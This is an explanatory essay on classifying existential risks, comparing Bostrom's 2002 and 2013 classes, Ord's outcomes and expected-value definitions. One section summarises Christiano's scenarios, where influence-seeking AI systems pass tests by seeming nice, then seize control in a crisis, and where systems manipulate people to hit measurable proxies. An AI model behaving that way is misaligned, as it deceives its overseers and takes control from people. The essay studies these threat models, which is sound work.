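The superintelligences in Bostrom's bangs and shrieks are dangerous because nobody can stop them. The first of his two whimpers, in section 7.1 of the 2002 paper, is a disaster in which no machine takes over. A posthuman civilization contains a great many minds competing for resources, and the competition gradually erodes what we value, without anyone making a programming mistake or ordering it.

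An appendix sets out the argument in eleven steps, which Bostrom offers as a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof. He considers the scenario more conceptually complicated than nearly all the others in the paper.

### How competition could remove what we value

The argument begins with the claim that selection could change a posthuman society far faster than it has changed us. Humans evolve slowly because a generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly wherever there were resources to run the copies. If they could foresee which traits would win, they could also adopt those traits immediately instead of waiting for competitors to drive them out.

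Selection would favour whatever helps a mind acquire resources and multiply, which might have little to do with what we care about. Bostrom calls minds that spend some of their resources on unproductive activities "hobbyists". Examples would be a mind that stops work to listen to music that doesn't make it work better, or one that looks after a friend who can never repay it. A rival with the same abilities and no hobbies would have more to invest, so it would outgrow a hobbyist.

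Humans and other primates evolved to play, which looks like a counterexample. Bostrom answers that play was presumably adaptive for our ancestors, and that nothing guarantees we would value the activities that are adaptive in future. Those activities might not even involve consciousness. He also argues that our own history is not evidence that evolution tends towards richer forms of life, because only intelligent creatures can ask the question. They would find a history that led to intelligence even if such histories were extremely rare.

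A companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways this could happen. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules that do each job better, until nothing is left that we would recognise as a person. The resulting society might be more intricate than anything that exists today, yet contain nobody whose welfare matters. In the other, minds stay whole but do nothing except work, because those that work constantly outcompete those that make time for love, jokes and games. Art and wit might still be useful as hard-to-fake signals of ability, but Bostrom replies that advanced minds may find more efficient ways to prove what they can do.

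Robin Hanson had already described a similar danger in a race to colonize the universe. Selection would favour probes that use everything they find to send out more probes. They could exhaust the resources of the reachable universe before anyone put those resources to better use.

Bostrom expects any civilization to reach physical limits eventually, and says that such an ending may be the best we can hope for. Running out of resources counts as a whimper only if humanity hasn't realized a good part of its potential by then. The evolutionary scenario counts as one because most of that potential goes to waste.

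### Falling behind and dying out

Hobbyists can lose in relative terms, owning a shrinking fraction of everything, though they may still be getting richer. They can also lose in absolute terms, with their possessions shrinking until the hobbyists go extinct.

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The wealth of the group with no hobbies grows at 5% a year, while the hobbyists' wealth grows at 4%. The hobbyists own about 28% of the total after 100 years and about 0.8% after 500, even though by then their own wealth has grown to roughly 330 million times what they started with.

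If the faster group can also seize 5% of the hobbyists' wealth each year, the hobbyists' annual growth factor becomes 1.04 × 0.95, or 0.988, so they get poorer. After 500 years they have about 0.24% of what they started with.

Bostrom thinks the kind of loss depends on whether property rights are secure. If nobody can take what the hobbyists own, more efficient minds can outgrow them only by acquiring resources elsewhere. Without that protection, both types compete for the same resources and the less efficient one dies out. The protection would have to be nearly perfect, and he notes that enforcing it over cosmic distances seems hard.

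Even with perfect enforcement, the outcome might be a whimper. The definition compares what a civilization achieves with what it could have achieved, so hobbyists who are very rich by our standards could still be living through an existential disaster. Bostrom says this depends on how much potential is wasted. That in turn depends on whether the lives of the faster group have value, which is also the dispute about machine successors.

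This kind of growth can't go on forever, because the reachable universe is finite. If property were secure, the groups' shares would stop changing once nobody could claim anything new. In the example, hobbyists would do far better if the expansion ended after one century rather than five. Without secure property, the end of expansion would make matters worse, because groups could then grow only by taking from one another.

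### A remedy that could cause a shriek

Bostrom's remedy is to change what selection rewards, for example by taxing minds without hobbies. The tax in the growth example would be small. While the two groups are equally wealthy, transferring half a percent of the faster-growing group's wealth to the slower-growing one each year would make both grow at 4.5%.

The tax works only if everyone pays it. If a society with 1% of the world's wealth refuses and keeps growing at 5% a year while everyone else grows at 4.5%, it will own half of the world's wealth after about 960 years. Bostrom concludes that a singleton, which could make the tax apply to everyone, may be the only way to avoid the whimper.

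Bostrom says that a singleton could contain a "highly diverse ecology" of independent groups and individuals, and he gives a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples of singletons. He leaves open whether a singleton will form.

A singleton strong enough to collect this tax at every star and prevent anyone from leaving the scheme could also impose one narrow set of values on a posthuman world. Bostrom lists this kind of intolerant world government among the shrieks. Concentrating power to prevent a whimper therefore makes a shriek possible, and the ruler's values could become impossible to correct.

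A government that taxed minds without hobbies could be dangerous even if it meant well, because it would have to decide which activities count as valuable hobbies. If it left out something important, selection would work against that thing everywhere at once. A singleton that only protected property wouldn't need to make this decision, so it would be less likely to produce a shriek, but hobbyists would still lose out relative to minds without hobbies.

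Bostrom thinks an evolutionary process or colonization race could be difficult or impossible to halt once it has begun, so the only feasible way to avoid a whimper may be to prevent it from starting. We might then need a singleton early, when we would know least about what a posthuman world could contain, which makes the conflict between the two classes harder to resolve. Bostrom doesn't discuss this conflict. In his policy advice, he says that "evolution into oblivion" may call for a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons do, and he favours a gradual shift from national security to an integrated international system.

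### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano (2019) applies the two words from Eliot's poem to much nearer events. In *What failure looks like*, he rejects the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity. He describes two failures he finds more realistic, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The slow failure happens because machine learning is better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether voting for her would lead to the society he wants. The gap between how well it serves these two kinds of goals widens as the methods become more powerful. In this scenario, the police reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints, and investors own more and more on paper while their advisers manipulate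 them into thinking that their money has an effect.

At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and correcting it also depends on trial and error with a measurable target. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a while. Christiano writes that by the time we spread through the stars, our current values are "just one of ...", and not an especially strong one.

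The second failure involves systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an influence-seeking system would perform well in order to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Reassuringly, training might shape a system's goals while the system is still too simple to benefit from seeking influence. But if influence-seeking systems did appear, they would be hard to remove, because testing for systems that seem nice favors those that are best at seeming nice.

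For a long time these systems would make themselves useful. If people dealt well with every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them. Then, during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, some automated systems would stop behaving as intended, worsening the crisis and causing others to fail. The influence-seeking systems would then gain more by competing for control of what comes afterwards than by cooperating. The change could also be quiet, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing happens.

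Christiano's account resembles the evolutionary whimper, since in both a selection process favours something other than what people want. But Christiano uses "whimper" and "bang" to describe the pace of a failure, while Bostrom's classes depend mainly on the outcome. In Bostrom's terms, Christiano's whimper probably isn't a whimper, because people lose their influence before any posthuman civilization arises. If one then arises with human values already marginal, the result is a shriek, because the loss is present from the start. Christiano's bang isn't necessarily a bang in the 2002 sense either, because he expects "lots of obvious destruction" and a total loss of control but doesn't say that everyone dies.

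Both stories in *What failure looks like* assume that many organisations are using AI throughout society. The faster AI improves, the less likely this is, and the closer Christiano's expectations come to the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside a single laboratory.

### Small harms that add up to a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the slower routes the "accumulative" hypothesis and contrasts it with a "decisive" one, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or causes an irreversible decline. In the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

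Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and household devices have become entry points for attacks on power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared. Each problem might be manageable alone, but together they leave the economy, the government and the armed forces so fragile that a modest shock in one spreads to the others.

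The argument connects existential risk with the ethics of present AI systems, which researchers in the two areas often treat as separate concerns. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his worries about existential risk from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's concerns about present systems, which he didn't regard as existentially serious. If social harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, reducing them also reduces existential risk.

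This distinction is between causes, so it doesn't correspond to Bostrom's distinction between outcomes. An accumulative catastrophe that left people alive without any prospect of rebuilding would be a crunch, and one whose final collapse killed everyone would be a bang. Kasirzadeh quotes Bostrom's 2002 entry on the badly programmed superintelligence as an example of the conventional view, which is fair for that entry, but Bostrom's paper also describes slow routes to disaster, such as the gradual depletion of resources and the evolutionary whimper.

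The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the hardest part of the accumulative hypothesis to establish. A collapse that lasted two centuries would be terrible but endurable in Bostrom's sense. Depleted resources might prevent a recovery, but he notes that preserved knowledge could make one easier. A society that collapsed in 2040 would presumably leave a great deal of knowledge behind.

### Economies, cultures and states that no longer need people

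Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because institutions need people to function. Once AI can do the work, that need disappears. People could then gradually lose their influence without any collapse, sudden advance in AI, or system plotting to take power.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the income. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose out to firms that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary.

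**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could be. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to one another would not have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

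Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and staff the offices that apply the law. Citizens can refuse to do any of these things. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. If machines also did the policing, a government could stop an uprising before it started.

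For each of the three, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing to competitors. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while the economy increasingly serves AI operations unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and food becomes unaffordable even though entertainment is almost free.

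The growth example applies here almost unchanged. A family that earns 5% a year on its investments and spends a fifth of that income on living will see its wealth grow at 4%, while an automated company that reinvests everything grows at 5%. In economic terms, ordinary human life is consumption that does not add to growth. Secure property would keep the family rich in absolute terms, as in Bostrom's argument, but that security would depend on a state that no longer needed the family.

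Gradual disempowerment differs from the 2002 whimper mainly in when it starts. Bostrom's decline begins after humanity has become posthuman, among minds that can copy themselves, while gradual disempowerment begins with today's institutions and could be complete before anyone becomes posthuman.

| Scenario | When the loss begins | How it ends | Closest class of 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's evolutionary whimper | After posthumanity arises | Valued ways of life shrink to almost nothing | Whimper |
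| Slow failure in *What failure looks like* | As AI spreads through institutions | People can no longer steer society | Shriek, or crunch if posthumanity never comes |
| Sudden failure in *What failure looks like* | As influence-seeking systems spread | Automated systems fail together and people lose control | Bang if everyone dies, otherwise crunch or shriek |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | With the social harms of AI | A shock causes permanent collapse | Crunch, or bang if everyone dies |
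| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | As AI replaces people at work | Permanent loss of influence, perhaps extinction | Crunch or shriek, but a slow extinction fits no class |

Kulveit and colleagues also differ from Bostrom on what counts as a disaster. For them, a permanent loss of human influence is enough, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose. Bostrom doesn't mention influence in his definitions. If machines that nobody controlled created an excellent posthuman world open to everyone, none of his four classes would apply.

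Classifications of AI risk soon adopted the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists "gradual loss of control" as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents. It follows Kasirzadeh in defining the risk as disruptions that build up to a critical event. But it then describes an economic path in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to survive, which could happen without any critical event. The two risks require different precautions. Reserves and backup systems can help a society withstand a shock, but they would do little for people whose work is no longer needed.

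### Whether people would let it happen

Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others, even though people would surely notice that they were losing control and could be expected to resist. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which lets them replace more workers.

They respond similarly to the hope that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income, it solves the immediate economic problem, but people who once supported the state through their taxes now depend on it for everything. The state then has more power over them and no longer has a reason to listen to them. The example is a good one, but this danger of redistribution is not inevitable, since pensioners who live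 on state payments still vote in large numbers.

Kulveit and colleagues don't think that aligning individual AI systems is enough, because each one could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from human interests. For example, a manager's perfectly obedient AI might advise replacing the staff, and every competitor's AI would give the same advice. People could ask their aligned systems how to remain in charge, and good advice would help them see the problem, but solving it requires an agreement that binds the competitors too.

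Jedlička (2026) makes a more general criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment are too deterministic about technology. He argues that they include only feedback that increases the risk and leave out feedback that would slow it. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

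Jedlička also points out that people act on what they believe about a technology. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Beliefs about AI could likewise create political movements and conflicts long before the technology has the predicted effects. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of a technological turning point.

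The charge of one-sided feedback is largely fair, though these writers do consider resistance. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens oppose surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Christiano expects populist demands for reform, and thinks some states may "really put on the brakes" but then fall behind economically and militarily. Resistance fails in both accounts, but Jedlička is right that these writers don't show it has to. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that it must, and they propose ways to detect the problem early, such as measuring AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

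The criticism is a reason to be less confident in any smooth path to disempowerment. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because Jedlička himself thinks reactions to AI could cause some of the most serious disruptions. Conflict might lead to sensible limits on AI, or it might persuade rival governments to automate their armies sooner.

Much depends on how far a country that restricted AI would fall behind. Suppose countries with 99% of the world's wealth agree on limits and grow at 4% a year, while a holdout with 1% automates everything. If the holdout grows at 5%, it would take almost five centuries to reach half of the world's wealth, leaving the others plenty of time to persuade it or change course. If full automation lets it grow at 20%, it would take about 32 years.

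## Later classifications and the measurement of lost value

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced his four classes. His new definition still covers extinction and a lasting loss of potential, but specifies that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord reduced the list to three outcomes in *The Precipice* (2020). Both schemes leave open how much value a future must lose before it counts as a catastrophe, and other philosophers have tried to define that loss more exactly.

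### Bostrom's revision of 2013

The new classes use technological maturity instead of posthumanity as their standard. A civilization is technologically mature when its capabilities give it nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that any civilization could achieve.

- Human extinction means that humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never gets there. Civilization might collapse and never recover, level off far below maturity ("plateauing"), or go through an endless cycle of collapse and recovery.
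- Flawed realization means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The flaw is dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly put it right later.
- Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later events permanently ruin them.

Flawed realization has two subtypes. In an unconsummated realization, a civilization never puts its mature technology to good use. In an ephemeral realization, it does so at first, but the way it reached maturity dooms it to decline.

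Bostrom values technological maturity because a civilization with mature technology could use matter and energy far more efficiently and reach resources far beyond the Earth, and so support enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives. This helps explain why his standard changed from posthumanity, which describes what kind of beings people become, to maturity, which describes what they are able to do. People who had mature technology but chose to keep their present bodies and minds would fail the 2002 test but pass the 2013 one.

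The change only partly answers critics of the earlier paper's transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp's sustainable society without major technological progress still counts as an existential catastrophe, now classified as permanent stagnation.

Bostrom also settles some questions that the 2002 definitions left open. In the four classes, he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which can include machines. He adds in a note that a mature civilization needn't have built every possible technology, as long as it could do so quickly if it wanted to. A sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines could therefore count as mature before it had built them all. The first class no longer requires extinction to be sudden, so it now includes slow extinction before maturity, which had no clear place in 2002.

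### Where the machines stand in the new classes

Bostrom's example of an unconsummated realization resembles the paperclip maker. Machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence and builds a civilization that might be rich and capable, but the machines have no conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy it. An unconscious paperclip maker with mature technology fits this description, and its future is therefore a flawed realization even though every human is dead. The name "human extinction" is misleading because that class can exclude cases in which all humans die.

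The machine that holds humanity back is also easier to classify than it was in 2002, when its class depended on whether it counted as a form of posthumanity. A superintelligence that could quickly invent whatever it liked already has mature capabilities, so the outcome is a flawed realization even if it builds nothing except guards. Plateauing fits a human government that blocks new technology, or a machine too weak to reach maturity itself. However, Bostrom's note is about a civilization of machines, and it isn't obvious that one machine guarding eight billion people is a civilization, or that its capabilities count as humanity's.

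Bostrom listed competition between machines as the first whimper in 2002, but in 2013 he moved it to ephemeral realization. If humanity reaches maturity split into rival factions that can no longer unite, evolutionary and economic competition among machine intelligences may wear away what was good at the start. He attributes the decay to a flaw in how humanity reached maturity, which fits his earlier worry that nobody could stop such a process once it had begun.

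Subsequent ruination therefore includes little besides outside enemies, such as hostile aliens. Bostrom says we don't need to worry about this class for practical purposes, because all we can do about it now is reach maturity in good condition.

### Ord's three outcomes

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and sorts catastrophes by the state the world ends up in. The first outcome is extinction. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but lose civilization for good. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact but permanently stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value.

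He divides dystopias by who wants them. A dystopia can be one that nobody wants, as when market competition becomes a race to the bottom or evolution favours traits regardless of what people value. A small group can enforce one on everyone else. Or most people can want one because they are mistaken about what is good. One of his examples is a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel, without realizing how much less valuable those machines are.

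Ord also writes that an AI takeover needn't involve extinction. Humanity would have given up control of its future, and the result might be decent or might be a permanent dystopia. He puts the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 1 in 10, and the total from all causes at 1 in 6. The 1 in 10 therefore includes outcomes in which humanity survives.

The next table places the five AI scenarios in all three schemes. Placements marked "stated" are Bostrom's or Ord's own, and those marked "inferred" follow from the definitions.

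| AI scenario | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine turns the solar system into a calculator | Bang (stated) | Flawed realization if the machine counts as humanity, otherwise human extinction (inferred) | Extinction (inferred) |
| Superintelligence takes over and enforces faulty goals | Shriek (stated) | Flawed realization (inferred) | Unrecoverable dystopia if people survive (stated for AI takeover in general) |
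| Machine keeps humanity alive but holds it back | Crunch or shriek (stated, if "whimper" in footnote 11 is a slip) | Flawed realization, or permanent stagnation if the machine isn't mature (inferred) | Unrecoverable dystopia (inferred) |
| Paperclip maker outlives humanity | Bang, or shriek if the machine counts as posthumanity (inferred) | Flawed realization (inferred from the example of unconscious machines) | Extinction (inferred) |
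| Many machines compete | Whimper (stated) | Ephemeral realization, a type of flawed realization (stated) | Dystopia that nobody wants (inferred from general remarks on competition) |

Flawed realization can apply to every row of the 2013 column. The 2013 revision makes it easier to classify a machine, but the class no longer indicates whether anyone is alive. Ord's scheme does, and it doesn't require deciding whether the machine's technology is mature.

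Ord's scheme also has unclear cases. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post on his book, points out that he sometimes writes "humanity (or our descendants)". If a machine can be a descendant, someone has to decide which machines qualify. His own example shows the difficulty. Replacement by unfeeling machines is a dystopia if people chose it, but presumably an extinction if the machines killed their makers by accident. A pleasant world under a machine that forbids new technology is also hard to classify. Civilization hasn't collapsed there, and its people might not call their lives "terrible". Ord does say in a note that permanently giving up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe if our potential is much greater than what we have now.

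### Definitions by lost expected value

Bostrom put no number on his "extremely narrow band" of 2002 or his "small part" of 2013, and Ord put none on "destruction". *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which at least makes the loss a quantity. Expected value is the sum, over all possible futures, of each future's value multiplied by its probability.

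They reach this definition by imagining two dictatorships. The first rules the Earth with inescapable surveillance for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano ends agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counted as an existential catastrophe, the volcano would be the catastrophe, although the regime had already done most of the damage. Bostrom's 2013 definition handles this case correctly.

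The second dictatorship leaves a slight chance of escape, and Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether such a takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it isn't, the definition misses the kind of event it was meant to cover, but if it is and people later escape, the loss wasn't permanent. In terms of expected value, the takeover is a catastrophe because it makes a good future much less likely. A later escape is a large gain in expected value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

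If the chance of escape disappears instead, they count a second catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is gone. This result is strange when little expected value remained. Suppose the regime is worth nothing, escape would bring a future worth 90, and the chance of escape is 1%. The expected value is then only 0.9, but losing that chance still counts as a catastrophe because it removes all the value that remained.

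Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend the term "extinction risk" when people mean extinction, because everyone understands it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another forum post, gives the same advice.

### What an event has to bring about

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the choices behind such definitions more closely. She begins with extinction and arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Because this wording includes "sentient", an unconscious paperclip maker that kills everyone causes extinction even if the machine keeps running.

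She doesn't think extinction is a sufficient definition, though, and her footnote shows one reason why deaths alone can't determine whether something is an existential catastrophe. An AI without feelings might replace humanity and then create large numbers of other beings with excellent lives, which she says needn't be one.

One alternative is to measure the value that an event actually destroys. Suppose you help someone across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent dictatorship. Your help would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not obviously wrong, since it wouldn't follow that anyone should have tried to stop you. Measuring expected value avoids this implication because nobody could have predicted the dictatorship.

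It also raises the question of whose probabilities to use. In Greaves's example of a secret lock-in, a dictatorship with advanced AI has made itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows. Suppose the resistance thinks it has an even chance of success, and that success would lead to a future worth 90 and failure to one worth 2. The expected value based on the resistance's probabilities is 46. When the resistance discovers the truth, that value drops to 2, a loss of about 96%. On a simple reading of the definition, the discovery is an existential catastrophe.

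Greaves would rather say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe that has already happened. Her solution is to ask what an event would cause instead of what we would believe on learning of it. Finding out about the lock-in doesn't cause the lock-in, so the discovery passes. Philosophers call the first operation counterfactual imaging and the second conditioning. In her preferred definition, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

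E[V] − E[V after *C*] > α × (E[V] − E[V after immediate extinction]),

where E[V] is the expected value of the world on the evidence available beforehand, "after" refers to imaging, and α is some large fraction. The bracket on the right is what she means by the expected value of humanity's future, namely the amount that would be lost if everyone died at once and painlessly.

She argues that "potential", made precise, amounts to the same thing. If potential meant the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing would ever reduce it, because even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow wouldn't reduce it much either. If potential meant how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible, many dictatorships would again not count as reducing it, because they are catastrophes precisely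 when humanity doesn't act well.

Greaves's definition doesn't require a permanent loss. In one deliberately unrealistic case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as large as in extinction, but no potential is permanently lost. Greaves suggests adding a condition of permanence if we want to exclude such cases and focus on realistic dangers.

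She says that setting α at 90% would do, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks this vagueness is desirable because the concept itself is vague.

### How the threshold changes the risk

That range is wide enough to change the answer completely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value | Expected loss against the best future |
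| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AI lock-in | 15% | 2 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Mediocre survival | 50% | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Near-best future | 30% | 90 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 100% | | 32.3 | 67.7 |

Extinction accounts for only 5 of the 67.7 points lost, and mediocre survival accounts for 45, or about two-thirds.

In the lock-in, expected value falls from 32.3 to 2, a loss of 94%. In mediocre survival it falls to 10, a loss of 69%. With α at 90%, only extinction and the lock-in count as existential catastrophes, and the total risk is 20%. With α at 50%, mediocre survival also counts, and the total risk is 70%. Two people who agree on every probability and value in the table could therefore report different risks if they set α differently.

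The result also depends on what we compare the future with. If we compare it with expected value, we have less to lose when our prospects are worse. Suppose the near-best future became impossible and its 30% probability shifted to mediocre survival. Expected value beforehand would be 8.3, so a mediocre future worth 10 would be slightly better than expected and couldn't be a catastrophe at any threshold, even though the people in it would have exactly the same lives as in the original example.

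Comparing every future with the best one avoids this. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who attribute this comparison to Bostrom, point out that it makes failing to achieve something wonderful a catastrophe. They find it more natural to reserve the word "catastrophe" for events. If life might have started on a planet but never did, it would be odd to call that a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

A reader of the online version of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* raised a similar doubt about space. If a small chance of settling the galaxy accounts for much of our expected value, an event that rules out settling it would be an existential catastrophe, and the reader wasn't sure it should be called one. Another reader replied that this is just what Bostrom has in mind, and that getting stuck should count even if billions of people go on to live good lives.

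### What this does to Maxipok

Bostrom kept maxipok, his rule of maximizing the probability of an okay outcome, in the 2013 paper. The rule requires a threshold between okay and not okay, and its recommendations depend on where that threshold is set.

One policy could eliminate the 5% chance of extinction and add it to the chance of mediocre survival. Another could leave the chance of extinction unchanged and shift 5 percentage points from mediocre survival to the near-best future.

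| | Today | First policy | Second policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an okay outcome if mediocre survival is okay | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Chance of an okay outcome if it isn't | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Expected value | 32.3 | 32.8 | 36.3 |

Maxipok recommends the first policy under the lower threshold for an okay outcome and the second policy under the higher threshold. The second policy adds eight times as much expected value as the first.

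A third policy could raise the value of mediocre survival from 10 to 40 without changing any probability. Expected value would rise by 15 points, far more than under either of the other policies. Under maxipok, the policy would be no improvement, because mediocre survival would either already count as okay or, if the threshold for an okay outcome were 50, still fall short.

None of this accounts for the people alive today, who have their own reasons to prefer the first policy. A one-in-twenty chance that they and their children will be killed is grave, whatever its effect on the long-term average.

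### Survival without most of the value

William MacAskill and his co-author argue that most of the value at stake lies in something like the mediocre row. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid one. He counts extinction and misaligned AI takeover as failures to survive.

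His example is a world with an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise the chance of getting that future by 20 percentage points, which adds 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible without reducing the risk would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If the chance of survival were 99% and the expected value given survival only 1%, the second gain would be 9,801 times as large as the first.

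The invented example is less extreme. If the lock-in is rounded down to zero, the chance of survival is also 80%, but the average value of surviving is 40. Solving the first problem would then add 8 points, and solving the second would add 48.

These ratios compare complete solutions, and no complete solution exists yet. MacAskill accepts that improving the future may be harder than preventing its loss, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of priority.

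MacAskill also uses the terms differently from Bostrom. He counts only a near-total loss of value as an existential catastrophe, so mediocre survival isn't one. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a mature civilization that permanently realizes a tenth of the value it could have might well be a flawed realization. Ord's wording leaves a further gap, because most of the value might never come about even if nothing destroys humanity's potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* ends by asking what to say if humanity keeps its potential but doesn't use it well.

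Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make the case for expecting such a future in a companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, with no war and hardly any animal suffering, and argue that even this might not be mostly great.

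On moral views where value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a wonderful civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, since some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A common-sense utopia confined to our solar system would achieve far less. Under Bostrom's "small part" test, that utopia would count as an existential catastrophe, which most people would take as a sign that the test is flawed.

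The other reason is that a single mistake could spoil a future even if the people in it are content. Digital minds might vastly outnumber biological ones, and society might treat them as property. Or it might give them full voting rights and lose whatever was distinctively valuable about human aims. The beings of the future might be blissful machines that know nothing and love nobody. That would be excellent if only experience matters, but disastrous if knowledge and friendship matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option is acceptable on every reasonable moral view, and they don't claim to know the right answers.

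They model this by multiplying separate qualities together, as Yudkowsky does in his argument about fragile value. In a simple version, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, the future at the 75th percentile about 0.034, and the one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible, about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures in this version would reach half the value of the best.

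The model's result depends heavily on how many factors there are and how independent they are, and no one has measured either. The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* notes that with hundreds of factors the average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, so that even almost hopeless efforts to improve the future would be worth more than efforts to survive. The reviewer thinks MacAskill understates this implication, but it could equally be a reason to distrust the model. The factors may not be independent, since a society that is good at noticing one kind of moral mistake is probably better at noticing others.

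### Objections to a single scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the numbers in these arguments using gambles. A future is worth 10 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who values mediocre survival at 10 must therefore be willing to give it up for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble, and by this definition they should value mediocre survival at more than 10.

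If mediocre survival were valued at 20 instead of 10, expected value in the example would be 37.3, and mediocre survival would lose 46% of it. That loss is below an α of 50%, so mediocre survival would no longer count as a catastrophe, and the total risk would fall from 70% to 20%. Nobody could observe whether 10 or 20 was the right value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views on which, of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone might reasonably think that a poor but self-governing world and a comfortable one under a benevolent machine can't be ranked, and so decline to give a number. That person couldn't use the gamble test to place the AI lock-in on the scale.

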